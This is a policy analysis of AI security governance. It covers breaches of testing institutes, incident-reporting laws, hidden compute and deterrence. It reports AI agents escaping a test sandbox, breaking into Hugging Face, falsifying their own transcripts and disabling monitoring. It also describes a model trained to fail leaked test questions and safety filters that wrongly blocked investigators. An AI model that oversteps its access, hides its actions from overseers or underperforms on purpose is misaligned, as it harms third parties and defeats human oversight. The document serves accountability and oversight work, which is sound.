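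Days earlier, the FBI had said it was investigating a breach involving a database of fugitives that police across the country use. According to *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026), officials cited no wider attack behind the incidents at the Treasury, CIA, ODNI and FBI. But Greig relayed reports that the hackers in the CIA case had used Artex, a Chinese-made tool that lets any language model automate several stages of an intrusion. If those reports are right, a campaign against many agencies at once would need far fewer skilled people than before.

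Officials made most of these statements within a day or two of the news, when investigators usually know little. The SEC fixed the flaw in EDGAR in October 2016, but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen filings. The unverified report of suspected Chinese intrusions into sensitive CIA and FBI networks followed in December. The November assurances may still prove correct, but a developer deciding whether to send its security plan to Washington should give them little weight.

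### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

Classified networks have stronger protection, and the US center can test models on them. But at a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that Warner was describing a controlled exercise on the government's own networks, which posts online had turned into a story that an AI had hacked the NSA.

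An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a weaker version of Warner's claim. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner's claim therefore rests on his account of what a general told him, and the official's account contradicts the most striking part of it.

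Security specialists interviewed for IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) were also skeptical. Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. Adrian Sanabria said all the evidence since the model's release suggested that it needed an expert's guidance to find significant flaws. He was speaking in June about one model, and newer models may need less help.

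Williams's objection is a good reason to keep an institute's secrets on an isolated network. But it also implies that the secrets' security depends mostly on that isolation. If the software inside is full of old flaws, one bribed employee or one infected storage drive could expose everything on the network. Williams's colleague Aaron Turner therefore recommended dividing classified networks further and isolating the systems that are hardest to update.

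### Leaked tests and doubted findings

A leak from a testing institute could let a thief exploit developers' weaknesses. It could also make the tests unreliable. Suppose an institute has 300 secret questions about weapons and considers a model too dangerous for general release if it can answer half of them. If 100 questions leak, a dishonest developer whose model can answer 60 percent could train it to fail those 100. The model would then answer 60 percent of the other 200, or 120 questions, and its overall score would fall to 40 percent, below the institute's threshold.

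A leak could also cause the opposite error for an honest developer. If the leaked questions and answers spread online and ended up in the developer's training data, a model that could otherwise answer 40 percent of the test might have memorized all 100 leaked answers. It would also get 80 of the other 200 questions right, so it would score 60 percent and look too dangerous to release. An institute can detect both problems by keeping some questions on a separate machine and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. This helps only if the thief did not get both sets, and the institute still has to replace the leaked questions.

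A breach may also make people stop believing the regulator. Suppose an institute approves a model in March, then discovers in September that an intruder has been in its network since January. The result may be correct, but the institute has to show that nobody changed the questions, the scores or the report. Repeating 40 evaluations at two weeks each would take one team more than a year and a half. Meanwhile, companies can blame the hackers for findings they dislike, and critics can do the same with approvals.

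Public logs of hashes, like those that protect web certificates, would help with outright forgeries. To prove a forgery, the institute would have to reveal the original document, but if it hashed each message separately, it could reveal only the disputed one. Hashes would have been little help to the European Medicines Agency. If the individual emails were authentic, hashes would have confirmed that without showing that their arrangement was misleading. A regulator can answer a selective leak only by giving the missing context, which is easier if it has already published its reasoning.

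Developers can lose trust in an institute too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Whatever the companies' reasons, one serious leak would give every developer a defensible reason to refuse testing.

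### One expert office or several

Concentrating expertise makes sense because few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of the knowledge they need is secret. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state testers are uniquely able to use national security information. Too little expertise is also dangerous. A 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology found that the US government could not verify AI developers' claims. Respondents also worried that the government's dependence on the industry's knowledge could let companies shape their own regulation, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

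Concentrating data is harder to justify. Suppose ten developers each send their security plan to the same office, which has a 5 percent chance each year of a breach that exposes all ten. The office would lose half a plan a year on average (0.05 × 10), usually losing none and occasionally losing all ten. If the plans were split among ten offices, each with the same independent risk, the average loss would be the same. There would be a 40 percent chance each year of losing at least one plan (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but almost no chance of losing all ten.

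Real attackers choose their targets, and an office with ten plans is worth more effort than an office with one. But it may also be able to afford better guards. If keeping all ten plans in one office cut the yearly risk from 5 percent to 2 percent, average losses would be lower, though a state planning to attack the whole industry would still prefer that office as a target.

A regulator's copy of a document adds to the risk of loss, because the developer keeps its own copy. If a developer and four public offices hold the same plan, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing it within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5 percent if only the developer holds it. Governments that share developers' reports to avoid duplicate paperwork should therefore ask whether the second office needs the document or only the conclusion. Experts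 can work in one institute without keeping every company's files there.

### Holding less

Regulators can protect a developer's documents most reliably by not holding them. They could ask for less, as the EU's AI Act requires, and read the most sensitive material at the developer's office instead of taking a copy. They would keep their own conclusions and a hash of what they read. In a later dispute, the developer would have to produce the document, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed it. The developer might claim to have lost the document, so the law would need a serious penalty for failing to produce it.

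Evaluators can publish their methods while keeping their test questions secret. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what its users could do without it. Publishing such methods leaves attackers less to steal and lets outsiders find mistakes in them.

Deleting reports sooner limits what an intruder can steal. An office that receives 40 confidential reports a year and never deletes any has 200 after five years. If it deletes each one after six months, it has about 20 at any time. An intruder who stayed undetected for six months would also read the next 20 as they arrived, so the total loss would be about 40 reports instead of 220. Deletion should be automatic, as the case of the chemical plants' plans shows. CISA had not emptied the database when the intruder arrived,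 even though the program had ended.

Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights where they already are. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside AI companies, modeled on federal oversight of big banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon already places staff in its contractors' factories. Examiners would see more than they could from outside and could leave most documents in the building. But people who spend years in a company may come to share its views, so regulators would probably have to rotate them.

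The developer also owns the computers and could record the institute's questions during the test. Running the test in an isolated room, on a machine both sides have checked, would reduce this risk. The developer loads the model, the institute loads the questions, only the agreed results leave, and both sides watch the drives being wiped or destroyed. This resembles the trusted cluster in proposals for AI treaties, and raises the same problem of finding a machine both sides trust. But a company that wants to sell its model in its own country is likely to cooperate more than a rival state would.

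Such a room should normally be at the developer's site rather than the institute's. The institute can replace leaked questions, even if writing new ones takes thousands of hours, but nobody can recall leaked weights. The exception is a test that uses classified information about weapons, which a government may refuse to take into a private building. The developer would then have to send the weights to a government room, which would need to be at least as secure as the developer's site.

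Isolation doesn't suit every test. The British institute had given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. A simulated internet is safer, but a model might do worse on it than on the real one, or notice that it is being tested. More generally, evaluators with less access and less time are more likely to miss a dangerous ability or see one that isn't there.

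An office that stores very little information about developers may also be slow to respond in an emergency. If a developer reports a serious incident, as European and Californian law requires, officials may need its security plan that night, when the developer's staff are busy and its network may be down. Officials could keep a short encrypted summary of the plan offline, listing whom to call and where every copy of the model is stored. The summary would still interest a thief, but it would be much less useful than the full plan.

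## Incident reporting when intrusions go unseen

A government office can respond to a stolen model or an escaped AI agent only after someone notices the problem and reports it. California and the EU already have reporting rules for developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

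### What developers must report

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
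| Start of the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident happened | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Theft of weights | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury | On the list, with no mention of injury |

The entry for the start of New York's clock comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which describes the law before its final amendments. All three clocks start only when the developer knows something about an incident, so a theft it doesn't notice triggers no deadline.

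California's law covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights," but only if this "results in death or bodily injury." New York's definition has a similar condition, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article. If a foreign agency copies a model and nobody gets hurt, neither law requires the developer to report the theft. If the agency uses the copy a year later in an attack that kills someone, the developer can report the incident only if it knows about the theft, the death and the connection between them.

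The EU code is broader. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, serious cybersecurity breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights," meaning that an unauthorized person or the model itself accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. But the code is voluntary, and it defers to the definitions in the AI Act, under which an incident is serious if it causes harm such as a death or serious damage to property. A developer could therefore argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it causes such harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

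The rules also require different amounts of detail. California requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. The EU code also requires the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident. California's reports are exempt from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

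### How much reaches the authority

Suppose that developers detect half of all intrusions, correctly understand 60 percent of those they detect, and report 80 percent of those they understand. The authority then learns of

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24,

or 24 percent of intrusions. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers. If heavier fines made developers report everything they understood, the result would rise only to 30 percent. Perfect detection would raise it to 48 percent.

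The average can also hide the most important cases. Suppose criminals carry out 80 of 100 intrusions and states the other 20, and developers detect 60 percent of the criminal intrusions but only 10 percent of the state ones. They still detect half of the total (48 + 2), but the authority hears about only one of the 20 state intrusions.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, reports that the median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) in its 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). For espionage it was 122 days. Some intruders hide in network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Intrusions with one program used this way, BRICKSTORM, lasted nearly 400 days, while organizations typically keep logs for 90. An organization that found an intruder after 400 days would typically have lost the logs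 from the first 310.

Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, and outsiders alerted them to the rest. Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that somebody has found, so the 52 percent is a share of detected intrusions rather than of all intrusions, and true dwell times are probably longer than those it reports.

For espionage, the dwell time matters much more than the legal deadline. If a developer discovered a theft after 122 days, its report would be due on day 125 under New York's deadline, day 127 under the EU code and day 137 under California's law, assuming the theft qualified as a reportable incident. By day 122, a thief limited to 100 kilobytes per second could already have copied a one-terabyte model.

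### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of what the agents were doing several times. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
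- **July 5:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the flaw, then resumed hacking tests on July 7.
- **July 8 to 13:** Agents reached the internet through another flaw and broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.
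- **July 19 and 20:** Another alarm led OpenAI's staff to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's main failure in the reporting chain was that it did not understand what it had detected. The June 27 alarm came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

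Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI that sorts its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions with commercial AI models, but their safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

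California's emergency office told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The law's text is less clear-cut. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The exclusion applies only to this kind of deception, and only when the test was designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Sixteen days after the hearing, the evaluation group METR reported that agents had falsified some of their own records. The office might therefore have had grounds to demand a report, although the deception would also have to show a materially higher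 risk of catastrophe.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can reconstruct with good access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

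The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its machines but could not read their reasoning.

Even these records were missing some messages, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, or about 90, though METR saw only small changes. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable." OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope, so METR did not examine why staff let the test continue in June.

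California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and called the company's response "extensive and transparent" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

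If the numbers in the complaint are right, OpenAI had detected and recognized dozens of incidents that the public never heard about. The state learned the larger number from an investigation, not from SB 53 reports. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

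### Late, disputed and private disclosures

Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, one had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so the police were unlikely to report it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable." Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

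An intrusion can remain hard to assess even when the intruder describes it. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for outside security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. An authority could settle much of this dispute by comparing both companies' logs, but neither state law would have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

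OpenAI kept an earlier intrusion private for more than a year, until the *New York Times* revealed it in July 2024. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Because they kept the intrusion private, nobody outside the company could check whether they were right about the hacker.

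### Identifying the intruder

*Attribution* means working out who is behind an intrusion. It matters because each kind of intruder calls for a different response.

| Intruder | Likely use of stolen weights | Urgent response |
|---|---|---|
| State | Secret use by its own agencies | Involve intelligence agencies and look for other ways the state may still have in |
| Criminal | Ransom, sale or publication | Call the police and warn likely victims |
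| Insider | Sale, or use at a competitor | Close the person's accounts and preserve evidence |
| Misbehaving model | Running copies of itself without supervision | Stop the model and check every system it could reach |

Confusing escaped AI agents with foreign attackers can be dangerous in either direction. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, the United States would probably call it espionage and eventually respond with an indictment or sanctions. A government that mistook escaped agents for a foreign attack could therefore punish the wrong country while the agents kept running. Conversely, a developer that mistook a spy's activity for its own model's might shut the model down and stop looking while the spy was still in the network.

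Tracing the July intrusion to its source depended on records from two companies. OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had replaced, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Both had also found the same account at a third company, where the agents had stored their tools. On its own, Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an AI system, but not whose it was.

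Logs are weaker evidence if the intruder could have edited them. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a state and a misbehaving model are equally likely, then finds logs that point to the model. If such logs would appear in 95 percent of cases with a misbehaving model and 5 percent of cases with a state, the probability that the model did it rises to 95 percent. But if a state could edit the logs and would plant this evidence half the time, the probability is only

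0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66 percent.

This problem is not limited to states. According to Boone, the California complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Reducing what goes unseen

Developers could send their logs to an outside party as they create them, so that an intruder who later takes over the network cannot change the earlier entries. To protect secrets, they could keep the logs themselves and send only hashes at fixed intervals, which would expose later changes. A missing hash would prompt questions within hours. But a hash could not restore a log that an intruder had deleted, so the most important logs need a full copy elsewhere. Kutscher recommends keeping logs in central storage for much longer than 90 days. That helps against hackers, but a company that controls the storage can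 still edit the logs. No form of storage helps if the intruder can stop the machine from recording an action.

Victims and other outsiders can report what a developer misses or conceals. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and New York's office will have to as well. The EU code commits developers to telling users and other companies how to report incidents. If developers report 24 percent of incidents and outsiders independently report 30 percent, the authority learns of 47 percent (1 − 0.76 × 0.70). An authority can also connect reports that look unrelated. If OpenAI had reported the compromised server on July 5, officials might have recognized the server's name in Hugging Face's evidence before OpenAI did.

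Outside reports are most useful when a model attacks somebody else, and much less useful when a thief copies weights, because the developer is the only direct victim and still has the original. Outsiders might notice the theft only later, for example if a criminal offers the model for sale.

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. The July 5 compromise was close to one, because at that point OpenAI had found no harm outside the company. The EU code requires developers to include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses, in their serious incident reports, but it does not require a separate report of every near miss. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers less reason to stay silent.

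Stronger protection could prevent regulators from fining a developer solely on the basis of a prompt and honest near-miss report. Without this protection, other developers may conclude from the California lawsuit that keeping a list of 80 incidents is risky. METR similarly wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced its drafting and redactions. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for harm by being the first to report it.

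Random audits can catch incidents that a developer misunderstood or concealed. Suppose a developer dismissed 2,000 security alerts last year and should have reported 5 percent of them. An auditor who examines 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that should have been reported (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But SB 53 does not require outside audits, according to Mission Local. The final RAISE Act omits both audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

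METR wants independent researchers to look for the root cause of any serious incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behavior. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The July investigation happened only because OpenAI invited the researchers in.

An audit of alerts cannot find an intrusion that never triggered one. To estimate how often a developer misses intrusions, a regulator could hire specialists to break in without warning the security staff and count how often the staff notice. Ten such tests would give only a rough estimate. If the staff caught five, the true detection rate could be from about 19 to 81 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A skilled state would also probably be harder to catch than the testers.

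## Safeguards that still work when attackers usually win

Break-in tests might show a regulator that a capable attacker gets into any networked system and often goes undetected. Not every network is that weak, but assuming they all are is a useful way to test safeguards. The test for each safeguard is which computer people still have to trust, and what they can do once an attacker controls it.

### Limits on chip-making

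An intruder who copies a chip factory's plans still doesn't have the factory. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. With so few sites, governments could post inspectors at each one to count the goods that leave and follow them to a registered data center. If someone corrupts the production records, inspectors can count the goods again. If the numbers still don't add up, governments can halt production without relying on a trusted computer.

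These limits do nothing about chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for, and a tenth of those would be enough for a large secret site.

### Finding a hidden data center

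Take a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) and uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW) for each H100, including cooling. It holds about 70,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the site completes a run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (70,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 41 days.

Newer chips do more computing with the same power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives ratings for two kinds of Nvidia Blackwell server. By those ratings, the servers use about 0.79 and 0.66 kW before cooling to match the computing power of one H100, which uses 1.28 kW. With the same 10 percent allowance for cooling as in the first calculation, 100 MW of Blackwell servers can do the work of 115,000 to 137,000 H100s and would finish the run in 21 to 25 days.

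Such a site uses as much electricity as 83,000 American households. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four that were smaller. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data center needs large cooling towers or chillers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data center looks like a hospital's, and a 100 kW data center fits in a shipping container.

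A 100 MW site is therefore easy to see unless its owner disguises it. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out well-hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. One disguise is to put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes the extra load would be noticeable unless the factory draws at least five times as much as the chips. A 100 MW site would then need a factory that draws at least 500 MW, and only about 50 industrial sites in the United States average even 150 MW.

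The sea is a less likely hiding place for a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that powering and cooling 100,000 H100s underwater is feasible but that maintenance is a severe obstacle. A Meta training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and nobody can reach into a sealed capsule to reconnect a cable. Satellites and ship tracking could also reveal the construction work, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable. Once the capsules are running, though, their heat is unlikely to be detectable except in calm, shallow water.

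A cheater can avoid satellite detection more easily by spreading the work over a longer time. Doing the 10²⁶ operations over a year takes the computing power of about 8,000 H100s. A site using H100s would draw 11 MW, just enough for satellites to detect it reliably, but one using the more efficient Blackwell servers would draw only 6 MW. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a job that now takes a 100 MW site will fit into a 10 MW site in about 27 months.

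The inspecting state has to trust its own satellites and image archive, which the cheater would have to break into. The inspecting state can also check its images against commercial ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that a private group used commercial images to reveal new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The paper also suggests using infrared images, customs records and data on electricity use.

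### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater could also use *distributed training* across many small sites, where each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall examined sites with 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Such a site draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 households. That would stand out if the site had its own electricity meter, so the cheater would have to put the chips behind a bigger business's meter.

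Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are big enough to hide 16 chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations within two years would need about 131 of them. If inspectors visit *n* sites at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one when

(1 − 131/235,000)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *n* ≈ 5,400, or 2,700 visits a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000.

| Forbidden run | Sites needed | Visits a year for a 95 percent chance |
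|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more hiding places. A treaty with a low threshold is therefore much harder to enforce this way. The figures also assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

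Parshall assumes that electricity meter readings are accurate, but many meters are networked and an attacker could change their readings. A utility can check them by comparing the power entering a neighborhood with the total on its customers' meters. BC Hydro in Canada used this check to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, at up to 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. An attacker has to falsify both sets of readings consistently to escape the check. That is difficult for a private group but not for a government that controls the utility, so grid data is much better evidence in a government's own country than in a rival's.

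Random visits don't depend on the readings, but inspectors still need an accurate list of buildings and have to keep the cheater from learning where they will go next. If their schedule is on a hacked server, the cheater can move the chips before they arrive. It is safer to choose the building by rolling dice on the morning of the visit.

### Inspectors and witnesses

Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Counting chips requires no trusted computer, but inspectors have to look beyond the halls the owner shows them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that a declared data center could hide chips in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none. It suggests searching for undeclared equipment and putting cameras in rooms that should stay empty. With cameras, inspectors would again depend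 partly on computers.

An attacker can also falsify the inspection records. Suppose inspectors count 90,000 chips where there should be 100,000, and someone changes the figure in their database to 100,000. If both sides signed a paper form and kept a copy, they can easily discover the change. Paper doesn't help if a bribed inspector wrote down the wrong number. A second team, chosen by lot at short notice, could count again, though by then the owner may have borrowed chips to fill the gap.

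People who work on a secret project can reveal what instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, but uncertain because they depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Suppose a network of 131 sites involves 200 technicians, electricians and others, each with a 1 percent chance per year of telling an inspector. The chance that at least one talks that year is 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If threats reduce each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one talks falls to 18 percent. In practice, threats could lower it further, because punishing one witness may silence everyone else.

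A hacked tip line would give the cheater a list of people to threaten. Witnesses would be safer talking to an inspector in person, with no electronic record of their names. Inspectors could also routinely interview many randomly chosen employees in private, so that an interview doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Neither measure protects someone whose family is still under the control of the government they accuse, so that person needs a way out of the country before speaking.

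### Published plans and liability

A published safety plan contains no secrets for an attacker to steal. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. An intruder could change the copy on a company's website, but other people would still have copies of the original. The drawback, as with the caveats that Anthropic withheld, is that readers learn what a company promised but not whether its controls work.

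Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, and a court can impose it without having monitored the company beforehand. It can also encourage better security. If a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a theft that leads to $10 billion in damages, its expected cost is $200 million a year. A $50 million measure that halves the chance would cut that expected cost by $100 million.

This incentive works only if victims can prove where the harm came from, and much of the evidence may be in the company's own logs. The law could presume that missing logs would have supported the victims, which would give companies a reason to keep a copy offline. Liability also has little effect on a company that cannot pay, and none on the foreign agency that stole the weights.

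### Offline equipment and preparation

Simple equipment is easier to check, as the warhead detector built around an Apple IIe processor showed. Inspectors at a data center could bring a power meter with no network connection, a film camera and paper forms. An attacker would then have to reach each device physically or through its supply chain, and one intrusion would no longer expose them all. Isolated equipment can still be compromised, since Stuxnet got into an isolated plant.

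A data center can also have a manual switch that cuts its power. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a GPT-4-era interview, Heim, a compute policy researcher, said he might want data centers to have "a big red off switch" for an AI that had spread through their machines. He doubted that shutting down programs remotely would be enough against sophisticated software. A manual switch works even if every computer in the building is compromised, but someone on site has to be willing to use it. Operators should practice using it, because people may hesitate to shut down a site that hospitals or banks rely on.

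None of this helps once a dangerous ability is widely available, whether through theft, open models or better algorithms. Heim said that controlling compute would only delay the spread by some years. The remaining safeguards reduce the harm people can do with the ability. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can practice working on paper, and electricity companies can stock spare parts for a damaged grid. These measures work equally well whether an attacker stole a model or downloaded it legally.

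Some defenses, however, again require trusting a computer. Heim and his interviewer discussed a future where governments use superior AI systems to stop criminals' systems, too fast for people to take part. The interview's summary calls this future "more terrifying than reassuring." A government that relied on such a system would have to trust one computer more than any regulator does today. Spare parts and paper procedures are much less powerful than such a system, but nobody can turn them against their owner.

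### When cheaters cannot keep secrets either

If attackers usually win, a state that secretly breaks a treaty cannot count on hiding it, because its rival's spies might read its plans, training logs or staff messages. Each state could then check the other's compliance by breaking into its networks, without new chips or permission to inspect anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts go further and argue that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived.

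The argument is fairly convincing for large projects at known companies. It is weaker for a hidden site, because a spy must first discover that its network exists. A careful cheater could also run the forbidden project on isolated machines and keep only ordinary work on the networks that spies are likely to read. The cheater could plant false files on those networks too.

Even a correct discovery is hard to use because, as Baker and colleagues note, third parties have difficulty verifying what intelligence agencies report. A state may have to publish its proof to persuade its allies, but doing so may reveal how it got in and end its access. Small countries may have no such access and would have to believe whichever power they trust more.

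The same access lets a spy copy the weights. Theft might keep two rivals roughly equal, but it would give more people access to dangerous models. Weak security therefore helps governance only if states would rather see each other's work than protect their own from theft.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to base deterrence on this shared vulnerability. They expect states to fear that a rival could dominate everyone else if it alone had *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at almost all mental tasks. A threatened state would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead. The paper calls the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

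States would escalate step by step, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical attacks on data centers. To keep this from turning into a wider war, the proposal calls for states to explain the steps in advance, keep AI chips away from extremists and let each other observe their projects, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed surveillance flights. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage became impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited missile defenses.

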